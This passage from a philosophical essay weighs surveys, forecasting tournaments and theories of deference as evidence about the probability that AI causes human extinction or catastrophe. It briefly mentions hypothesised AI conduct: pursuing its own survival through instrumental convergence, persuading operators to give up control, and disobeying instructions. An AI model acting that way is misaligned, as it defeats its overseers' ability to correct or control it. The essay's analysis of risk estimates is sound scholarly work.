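Later polls may not be fully independent of earlier ones. The invitations linked to AI Impacts' past surveys, although the group says those pages did not give extinction any prominence. Kauk (2026) provides an extreme case in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which include published polls of experts. Human respondents also read about polls, though nobody has measured how much this affects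 their answers.

### Forecasts of when AI arrives

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast. In the 2024 round the date was 2042. The expected date can change without much change in the estimated danger, though people sometimes treat the dates as estimates of danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment on the general wording stayed at 5% and the mean rose by half a percentage point.

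The figure that *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) takes from the forecasting site Metaculus is also a date. In April 2026, the site's median forecast for the arrival of AI that could fully automate human labour was 2032. Turning that date into an estimate of catastrophe requires a probability that things go badly once such AI exists. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for a person's probability of catastrophe, usually extinction this century, and Growiec and Prettner write p(doom|TAI) for the probability given that transformative AI has arrived. Someone who puts p(doom|TAI) at 10% and the chance that transformative AI arrives at 50% is committed to only a 5% probability of catastrophe from transformative AI. The last question in the table above is conditional in this way, and the first three are not.

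The forecasts of arrival also show how much these respondents' answers can depend on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations, the date with even odds was 2116, which was 69 years later than when they asked about all tasks, though the two events sound nearly the same.

### The forecasting tournament

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, as well as experts. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams over several months.

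The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. They could not do this for extinction by 2100, because the result would come too late and nobody would be alive to be paid if extinction occurred. For such questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. They also offered rewards for good explanations and for persuading people. These rewards give forecasters a reason to take the question seriously and to understand their colleagues' views, but they reward being right about extinction only if those colleagues are right about it.

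The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, so the middle half of their estimates spanned a factor of nearly fifty. Only about a quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more.

The second step of the reply, as people usually state it, is therefore false of most superforecasters. A defender can easily repair it by dropping the claim about one per cent and saying that the typical member of both groups gave a figure well above minute. A probability of 0.38% is about one in 260, thousands of times higher than the one-in-a-million threshold that some people propose for "minute". This weaker claim is enough to answer someone who objects that the probability is too small and puts it at one in a billion, but the defender can no longer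 quote 5% or 10% as what "the forecasters" think.

The experts and the superforecasters in the tournament persuaded each other very little. After months of argument, with money available for changing minds, they remained far apart, and they disagreed most about AI. Perhaps neither side had arguments that should have persuaded the other, or perhaps one side did and the other failed to respond. The forecasts don't show which. Anyone who wants to take a number from the tournament has to choose between the two groups' estimates.

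A related experiment by Karger's team gives more reason to doubt such figures. As Grace and colleagues describe it, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen the odds of other improbable events gave much lower estimates. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million, below even the threshold of one in 10 million that Huw Price set for ignoring a threat to the species.

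Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from such a large effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which suggests that seeing more examples of rare events would not radically lower the answers. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a test. Someone could run one by asking two random groups of researchers the AI Impacts question and showing one group a list of known small risks, and a defender of the reply should want to see the result. Until then, an objector can suspect that some people write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

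The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since asked experts, experienced forecasters and the public about AI catastrophe again. In late spring 2026 it asked about a disaster that killed at least 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people), according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article. The article concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. Since extinction would also kill at least 10% of the population, the probability given for this question should be at least as high as the probability given for extinction, and it would be a mistake to quote the two side by side as a trend.

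### Why the experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and 111 of them, about 10%, responded. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas, but did not ask for probabilities.

Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think that engineers should worry about a one-in-a-thousand disaster and that most people who discuss it exaggerate. Field's 77% figure is good evidence that concern is respectable among people who build AI systems, but it doesn't show whether they put the probability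 at 10%, 1% or less.

Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and others saw it as an agent likely to develop drives of its own. The first group knew less about the ideas used in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents knew well or fairly well the idea of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates the ignorance he measured. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

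He suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, the reply from estimates would be somewhat stronger, because the low estimates would come from people who don't know the research. But the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Around a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They were the most familiar with the vocabulary and by far the most concerned, so they alone could produce much of the correlation.

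The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who find the danger plausible may go on to read about it, while people who find it silly may never learn the terms. Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then repeated the nine statements. Their opinions changed only slightly, too little to show that the reading had any effect. One excerpt is not much to read, and only 87 people reached this stage, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics simply lack information.

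Someone who doubts that the estimates are credible can accept all of Field's findings, much as an atheist can accept the results of a poll of theologians. A correlation between reading the safety literature and believing it doesn't show whether the literature is any good.

### Other samples and other catastrophes

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much the answers depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to people who attended a talk at Harvard by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected. They had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which could push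 the answers up.

The answer sheet offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%", described as very unlikely or impossible. For the averages, Kestin and Soares coded every answer in that range as 2.5%. Even if everyone in the hall had thought AI catastrophe impossible, the average estimate would have been 2.5%. An objector who thinks the risk is minute could therefore have answered honestly and still been counted in the averages as giving an estimate that is far from minute.

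Estimates from named individuals show the same selection problem even more clearly. In interviews published in 2026 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI methods, thinks the probability is effectively zero. A defender who cites only the worried researchers reports real opinions but leaves out views like LeCun's.

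"Catastrophe" is also used broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carry on as usual. A million deaths would count as catastrophic, and so would a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The results are therefore less alarming than they first look beside those from AI Impacts. These harms are serious and worth preventing, but the estimates can't be used to answer a Pascal objection to the claim that AI might end humanity, because nobody thinks that preparing for a $100 billion loss is a Pascal's mugging.

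Opinions about policy are even further from being estimates of catastrophe, because a wish to slow AI down could come from fears about jobs or misinformation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, 34% preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted, or the two surveys may have asked different people different questions.

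Nearly all these surveys ask for a number, and respondents usually give one. AI Impacts found that even its most frequently skipped question was answered by 90% of the people who saw it. But someone who thinks the probability is impossible to estimate may still enter a figure when a form asks for one, so the high response rate doesn't show that few researchers hold that view. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. This group shares the objector's view about credibility,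 and an average of the numbers in the poll would leave them out.

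## When someone outside a field should defer to its experts and forecasters

Most people take a doctor's word about a blood test and an engineer's word about a bridge. If a general rule explains why they are right to do so, it might also give the objector an independent reason to accept catastrophe estimates, since she could adopt the rule without having any opinion about AI. She would then be deferring, or moving her own probability towards the experts' because of their standing rather than the reasons they give. Price's advice is a rule of this kind, since he recommends listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are".

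The qualification matters more for AI catastrophe than for blood tests. To apply the rule, the objector has to work out who the experts are and how far to trust them before she decides whether the danger is real.

### How an outsider can judge an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and can't check most of what the experts say. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the arguments the experts exchange, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and their past record.

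A novice can learn something from an argument he doesn't fully understand. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never rebuts hers, the novice can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but he can take the pattern as a sign that she knows more. Goldman admits that this inference is delicate, because a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. The AI debate hasn't produced such a pattern. Experts and superforecasters argued for months in the 2022 tournament and hardly changed each other's minds, and survey percentages come without arguments.

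Credentials are easier to check. A degree shows that established people in a field think the holder has learned its basic methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone can train a model, but there is no degree in predicting how AI will affect humanity.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, although it's not obvious how a novice could tell which of the expert's answers were right. He answers that some statements are hard to check now but easy to check later. Today only someone with astronomical knowledge can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day can see whether it happens. Forecasts of extinction don't become checkable in this way. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance also expects survival, so survival tells us little about whether the forecast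 was right. Any useful track record therefore has to come from forecasts on other subjects.

The objector therefore finds little on Goldman's list that bears directly on this question. Unlike his novice, she also has an opinion of her own, and reasons for it. She thinks the probability is minute, or that nobody can know it. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her reasons once she has found an expert.

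### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

According to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a person who has identified an authority should stop weighing the evidence herself. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes her thesis that the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply joining them. She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law doesn't weigh his hurry against the risk of a fine at each junction.

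Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the main argument for deferring completely to an authority, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does. If she gives its opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules it, she falls back to her own error rate whenever she does so. She can match the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

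Lackey thinks the argument fails because other policies would do better, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong. To recognise such cases, a person has to keep using her own evidence. Otherwise, a churchgoer whose pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men would have to set aside everything else she knows about men and women.

Lackey also objects that the view gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. Outsiders face this problem with AI catastrophe. In the tournament, the typical expert put its probability at 3% and the typical superforecaster at 0.38%. An outsider who regards both groups as authorities can't adopt both figures, and Zagzebski's rule forbids her to weigh one against the other.

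Lackey thinks an outsider should treat experts as advisors, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and then reach a verdict on all the evidence. An advisor's opinion may practically settle the matter, but it is still a piece of evidence. This fits the weaker sense of the reply's third step, on which the estimators' judgement carries some weight but need not be roughly correct.

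Advisors also have to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is true, but Matilda has it from a competent colleague who had no time to explain the test results. Lackey allows that Matilda may know that her patient has cancer, but argues that she still shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't respond if the patient asked why.

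The researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had given the subject little thought may be worse placed than Matilda. One of them might be unable to explain why he wrote 5% rather than 0.05%, and he might not be relying on a better-informed colleague either. An outsider can still count his figure as weak evidence.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a more limited version of Zagzebski's view. Experts have usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has. If she adds her own evidence to their verdict, she may count it twice or weigh it badly, and will probably form a less rational opinion than theirs. But Grundmann thinks she should set her own reasons aside only if she has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence they lack, that they are relying on considerations from outside their field, or that people could rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

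Forecasts of AI catastrophe don't meet these conditions. Whether an advanced AI system would cause a catastrophe depends partly on what governments and companies do, and AI researchers have no special training in predicting that. Rational people may also be able to disagree about the evidence, since experts and superforecasters who had heard each other's arguments still gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight. So even on Grundmann's view, the objector can keep using her own reasons.

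### Disagreement and partial trust

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines complete deference in terms of probability. A listener treats a weather forecaster as an expert if his probability of rain, given that hers is x, is also x, for any x. If he knows something she doesn't, such as that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew it too. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. For example, if the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, the listener should conclude that she was crazy.

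Many objectors find extinction by AI as absurd as Elga's example of a rain of eggplants. Grundmann replies to such examples that sounding absurd is not by itself a reason to reject a claim. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host opens another to show that the prize isn't behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people in experiments don't switch, and many refuse to believe the mathematics. Grundmann does allow a layperson to reject an absurd forecast on grounds from outside the forecaster's field, such as using ordinary physics to dismiss a prediction that it will rain potatoes. An objector who finds AI catastrophe absurd also needs grounds from outside the forecasters' field to reject their estimates.

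Elga defends the equal weight view of disagreements between people who regard each other as equally good judges. Suppose two friends watch a horse race, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. If one of them decided that she was 70% likely to be right, the mere fact that they disagreed would give her evidence that she was the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that she should give both judgements the same weight. Wilson quotes Elga's full statement of the view in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. According to that statement, her confidence that she is right should depend on how likely she would have thought she was to be right in such a disagreement, before she thought the issue through.

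Suppose an objector puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a billion, and a researcher she had always considered as good a judge of such things as herself puts it at 5%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight and takes the ordinary average, she moves to about 2.5%. The same principle would make someone at 50% lower their estimate after meeting an equally good judge at 1%. Worried people who cite the equal weight view against sceptics should therefore expect sceptics to use the same argument.

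One rival to Elga's view is that a person may keep her opinion if she has in fact assessed the evidence correctly, however many of her equals disagree. This may be the right account of rationality, but it does not help the objector. It entitles her to ignore the estimates if her own view of AI is correct, and she and the defender are arguing about whether it is.

Elga explains how to use an advisor's opinion once one has decided how good a judge the advisor is, but he acknowledges that he has no substantive answer to how one should decide that. Whether to trust a dentist, a mathematics professor or a gossipy neighbour depends on the subject. We therefore can't use his principle to determine whether AI researchers are the objector's equals at forecasting extinction.

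### What a small amount of trust is worth

The defender can try to get around this gap by showing that a very small amount of trust is enough. Let c be the objector's credence that the experts are reliable on this question, p their estimate, and q the probability she would give if they were not. Her overall probability P should then be

P = c·p + (1 − c)·q

If she gives the experts only a 5% chance of being reliable (c), their estimate is 5%, and her own estimate (q) is close to zero, then her overall probability of catastrophe (P) is 0.25%, or one in 400. For P to be as low as one in 10 billion, c would have to be about two in a billion. The table compares the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey with the superforecasters' 0.38%, with q set to zero.

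| Credence that the estimators are reliable (c) | P if their estimate is 5% | P if their estimate is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 40 | about 1 in 530 |
| 5% | 1 in 400 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 260 million |
| 2 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 130 billion |

The calculation uses an ordinary average. The objector can't ask for a geometric mean here, because she is dividing her credence between the possibility that the experts are reliable and the possibility that they aren't, and the rules of probability determine how she must combine her estimates under each.

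People tend to forget that the answer also depends on q, the objector's own estimate of the risk. If the experts turn out to be unreliable, she is left with that estimate, not with a reason to think AI is safe. If her estimate is 10%, the experts' is 5%, and she gives them a 5% chance of being reliable, she ends up at 9.75%, so the experts have hardly changed her view. The calculation makes a dramatic difference only to someone whose own estimate is tiny.

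The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper about low-probability disasters such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They argued that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster assuming its main argument is sound. If physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, the chance that they made a mistake is much larger than that, and the possibility of error can account for most of the true risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results.

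Ord and his co-authors were discussing experts who said that a risk was very low. Most estimates for AI are high, so doubting the experts usually lowers P. But the objector who says that the probability is one in a billion is also claiming that a risk is very low, and she could be mistaken too.

### Whether the credence can be that low

The objector can answer that the calculation assumes what she disputes. She denied that the experts could judge this risk. The defender asks her to suppose a 5% chance that they can, but nothing in the formula supports 5% over 0.005%.

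The defender can reply that c doesn't need to be as high as 5%, because it could be thousands of times lower without making P minute. To make it minute, the objector would have to be extraordinarily confident in dismissing the experts. Someone who sets c at two in a billion, for example, is claiming that she could dismiss 500 million groups of experts with the same confidence and be wrong about only one. Hardly anyone can be that certain of anything about experts.

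General doubts about expertise can't justify such confidence. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. If that holds for AI, c should be low, perhaps very low. But a finding about experts in general allows for exceptions, and with the 5% estimate, even one exception in a thousand puts P at one in 20,000.

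Still, it is sometimes reasonable to trust a prediction that little. If a man in the street announces that the world will end on Tuesday, most people would put the chance that he knows something at far less than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors report a similar worry about their own reasoning. Critics said their argument might prohibit everything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will cause a disaster.

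In cases like these, the low credence comes largely from what the person predicts, and the same can happen with AI. Suppose an objector starts by giving the experts an even chance of being reliable. Her own study of the subject has convinced her that reliable experts would almost certainly find the risk negligible, and she gives only a one-in-a-million chance that they would say 5%. She thinks unreliable experts would say 5% about a tenth of the time. When she learns that the experts have said 5%, she applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and her c falls from one half to about one in 100,000. P is then around one in two million, which is minute by the one-in-a-million standard. She has treated the experts no worse than Elga's listener treats the eggplant forecaster.

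This is the best defence of a very low c, but it changes the argument. Her distrust of the experts now depends on a strong prior conviction that AI is safe, so her objection is about the size of the probability, and she needs to give the defender her reasons for that conviction. She also has to allow for mistakes in her own reasoning. If there is a 1% chance that her case for safety contains a serious error, and she would give the experts a 5% chance of being reliable if it did, c is at least one in 2,000. Multiplying c by the experts' 5% estimate of catastrophe makes P at least one in 40,000.

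Someone who doubts the experts' credibility will probably reject the whole calculation. She may say that she has no idea how likely the experts are to be reliable, and that multiplying an invented c by a baseless p gives another baseless number. She doesn't have to supply a value for c. But if she has no idea what c is, she also can't say that it is below two in a billion. She can therefore call the resulting probability of catastrophe baseless, but she has no grounds for calling it minute.

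### Choosing the experts

Machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers and forecasters give different estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, so an outsider has to decide whose estimate to use as p. She will be tempted to choose the group whose answer she likes.

Goldman distinguishes between a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many truths about the main questions of the field and has the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, she knows what the evidence and arguments are and what prominent people think of them. If astrology is false, an astrologer can still be an expert on it in the weak sense, but she has no knowledge of how the planets affect people's lives.

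AI safety researchers are experts on AI catastrophe in at least the weak sense, since they know the arguments better than anyone else. Calling them experts in the strong sense means believing that they have mostly reached true answers about how dangerous advanced AI would be. A defender who relies on their estimates because they are the experts on this danger may therefore be assuming that the danger is real. An outsider can check some of their work without assuming this, such as a demonstration that a particular system disobeys instructions, but success at such work doesn't show that they can put a probability on extinction.

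Choosing machine-learning researchers avoids the assumption, but their expertise may not cover the question. Grundmann defines expertise by method as well as subject. In Grundmann's example, an astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but once the comet is in the night sky, both can see it equally well, even though it still belongs to the subject of astrophysics. Similarly, skill at training AI systems may give no advantage over an economist or a historian in judging what societies will do with them.

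Superforecasters are the easiest group to choose without begging the question, because nobody picked them for their views on AI. But they may know less about the technology, and their track record is on short-range questions.

Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath on the difficulty of choosing between experts who disagree. McGrath says experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent, uncontroversial way to check who is right. She was writing about morality, but we have no such check for AI catastrophe either. Lackey answers that we can still tell which advisors explain the issues clearly and listen to objections. Those qualities make someone a good guide to the debate, but they give an outsider little reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 0.38%, since someone who has them may still be a poor forecaster.

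The choice of group matters a good deal for quoting a figure, but much less for judging whether the probability is minute. This is because 5% and 0.38% differ by a factor of only about thirteen, while people may reasonably differ over c by a factor of thousands. Adding experts who think the risk is effectively zero doesn't change this much either. If the outsider trusts them as much as the researchers who say 5%, she halves the contribution of the 5% estimate.

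### How much numbers add

People who cite the AI Impacts survey often mention how many researchers took part. A thousand experts are more convincing than five, provided they reached their opinions independently.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to sound the alarm when a danger is real as when it isn't. Her alarm should double the listener's odds that the danger is real. Ten alarms from researchers who judged the matter separately would multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. If nine of the researchers were repeating the tenth, the odds would only double.

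Goldman shows that even a follower who agrees with his leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no evidence if he would have agreed just as often had the leader been wrong. He adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the leader is right. For example, he might have carried out his own experiment or checked the leader's reasons for mistakes.

Most experts fall somewhere between complete independence and following a guru, and a formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what their numbers are worth. If n people make errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is as precise as the average of

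n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. With r = 0.2, the 1,321 researchers who answered the survey's general question in 2023 count as about five. However many more people answered, the result could never exceed 1/r, which in this case is exactly five.

The value of 0.2 is an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between researchers' errors about AI catastrophe, and it's hard to see how anyone could without knowing the true risk. With r = 0.01, the same respondents would count as about 93 independent opinions, and with r = 0.5 as two. But some correlation is very likely, because AI researchers study similar material, attend the same conferences and hear the same well-known warnings and dismissals. Goldman thinks such influences are common within a field, and he rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we should assume independence unless we have evidence against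 it.

Grundmann imagines an expert on mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and a thousand laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all the laypeople independently reach the same answer and the expert disagrees, Grundmann says that we should believe the laypeople. If each layperson is right 51% of the time, their agreement favours their answer by more than a hundred quadrillion to one, while the expert's disagreement counts against it by only nine to one. But if their errors were so correlated that they were equivalent to only five independent laypeople, their agreement would favour their answer by about 1.2 to one, and we should believe the expert.

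Shared errors weaken the evidence from sceptical majorities in the same way. If most engineers in a company think its product is safe because they all trust the same test, surveying more of them adds little evidence.

A larger survey of AI researchers therefore does little to raise c, the credence that they are reliable on this question. If their field gives them no way to judge the risk, another thousand of them can't judge it either. Agreement between groups with different training would be better evidence. The tournament provides a little of this, since the typical figures from both groups were far above one in a million. The groups had exchanged arguments, so their figures aren't fully independent, but the figures differed too much for the groups to have simply copied each other.

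## The case that catastrophe estimates have no credibility to lend

Even slight trust in the people who give catastrophe estimates is enough to raise an outsider's own probability well above a tiny one. Anyone who objects that the estimates lack credibility therefore needs a reason to withhold almost all of that trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of the estimates has a sound method behind it and that governments should not act on them.

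Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, begin by imagining that they have predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking for their evidence, since a probability has no authority of its own. But most probabilities people encounter, such as an insurer's, come from an established method, so people tend to trust a risk with a number attached more than one described in words, even when the number is a guess.

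They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust his judgement. They think none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

### What governments owe the people they restrict

Their conclusion is about public policy. They do not object to the forecasts as academic work, and they allow that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. But they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The people and businesses who would benefit from those models could fairly ask why, and someone would have to be able to explain how forecasters arrived at a number like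 5%, because the government can't just cite it.

This is a stricter standard than the reply from estimates has to meet. A court may refuse to hear a rumour that a sensible person would give some weight to elsewhere. Similarly, an estimate might be too poorly explained to justify a ban but still give a student choosing a career some reason to think the risk isn't minute. People who would die if a decision to do nothing led to catastrophe could also demand a reason for that decision.

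However, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim that applies outside government. They say forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's. If that is right, nobody should give the estimates much credence.

### Nothing to count and no theory to apply

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. Statisticians call the similar drivers a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, because the insurer could pick drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same type of car. But the resulting estimates might differ by only about 20%, which is close enough for setting premiums.

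Political events are harder to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecasting", on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so before, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps us estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, where most of the uncertainty lies.

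They admit that this is a difference of degree, since no event exactly repeats an earlier one. That leaves open how unusual an event has to be before forecasting stops working. Nobody has a good reference class for nuclear escalation either, but few people would tell a government not to judge whether a particular move in a crisis makes escalation more likely. Forecasters have also done well on events that many commentators got wrong. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, when some published articles still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

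That was an impressive forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of this kind. Forecasters can learn from many past invasions and military build-ups, but they have no past cases of superintelligent AI.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust. Asteroid impacts are the nearest real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

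Similar attempts for AI have mostly focused on computing power. Several researchers have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need roughly as many computations as a human brain, and then estimated that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and point out that they don't cover whether people would lose control of the machine.

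Even good data can also give unreliable estimates when the catastrophe is much larger than anything on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the estimate assumes that it continues for another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

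A similar count of deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would cover the systems that exist now, not the ones people are worried about. So neither the forecasters nor an objector who puts the probability at one in a billion can get their figures from the record.

### Numbers that come from judgement

A forecaster with no reference class and no theory has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament, where the experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile one. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100,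 while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the tournament participants' stated reasons reveal more than their numbers. Some forecasters speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with this speculation, but say anyone could have produced it.

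Critics of the estimates are probably right that an outsider can't tell from the forecasters' reasons whether the answer should be 10% or 0.1%. Disagreement on this scale means many forecasters are wrong by a large factor. It doesn't follow that the true probability is tiny, since it could be above or below all their estimates.

Estimates of AI catastrophe can also be wrong by a much larger factor than most guesses. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it is between ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong even a poor guess can be, but a probability can be arbitrarily small. titotal presents a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

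The form of the question can also change the estimate a great deal. In an experiment by Karger's team, college graduates gave a median probability of extinction by AI of 2% when they answered in percentages. The median was one in 30 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The examples may have lowered the answers, but titotal notes that percentages could equally have raised them, because people hardly ever use a percentage below one in daily life. Either way, at least one of the medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

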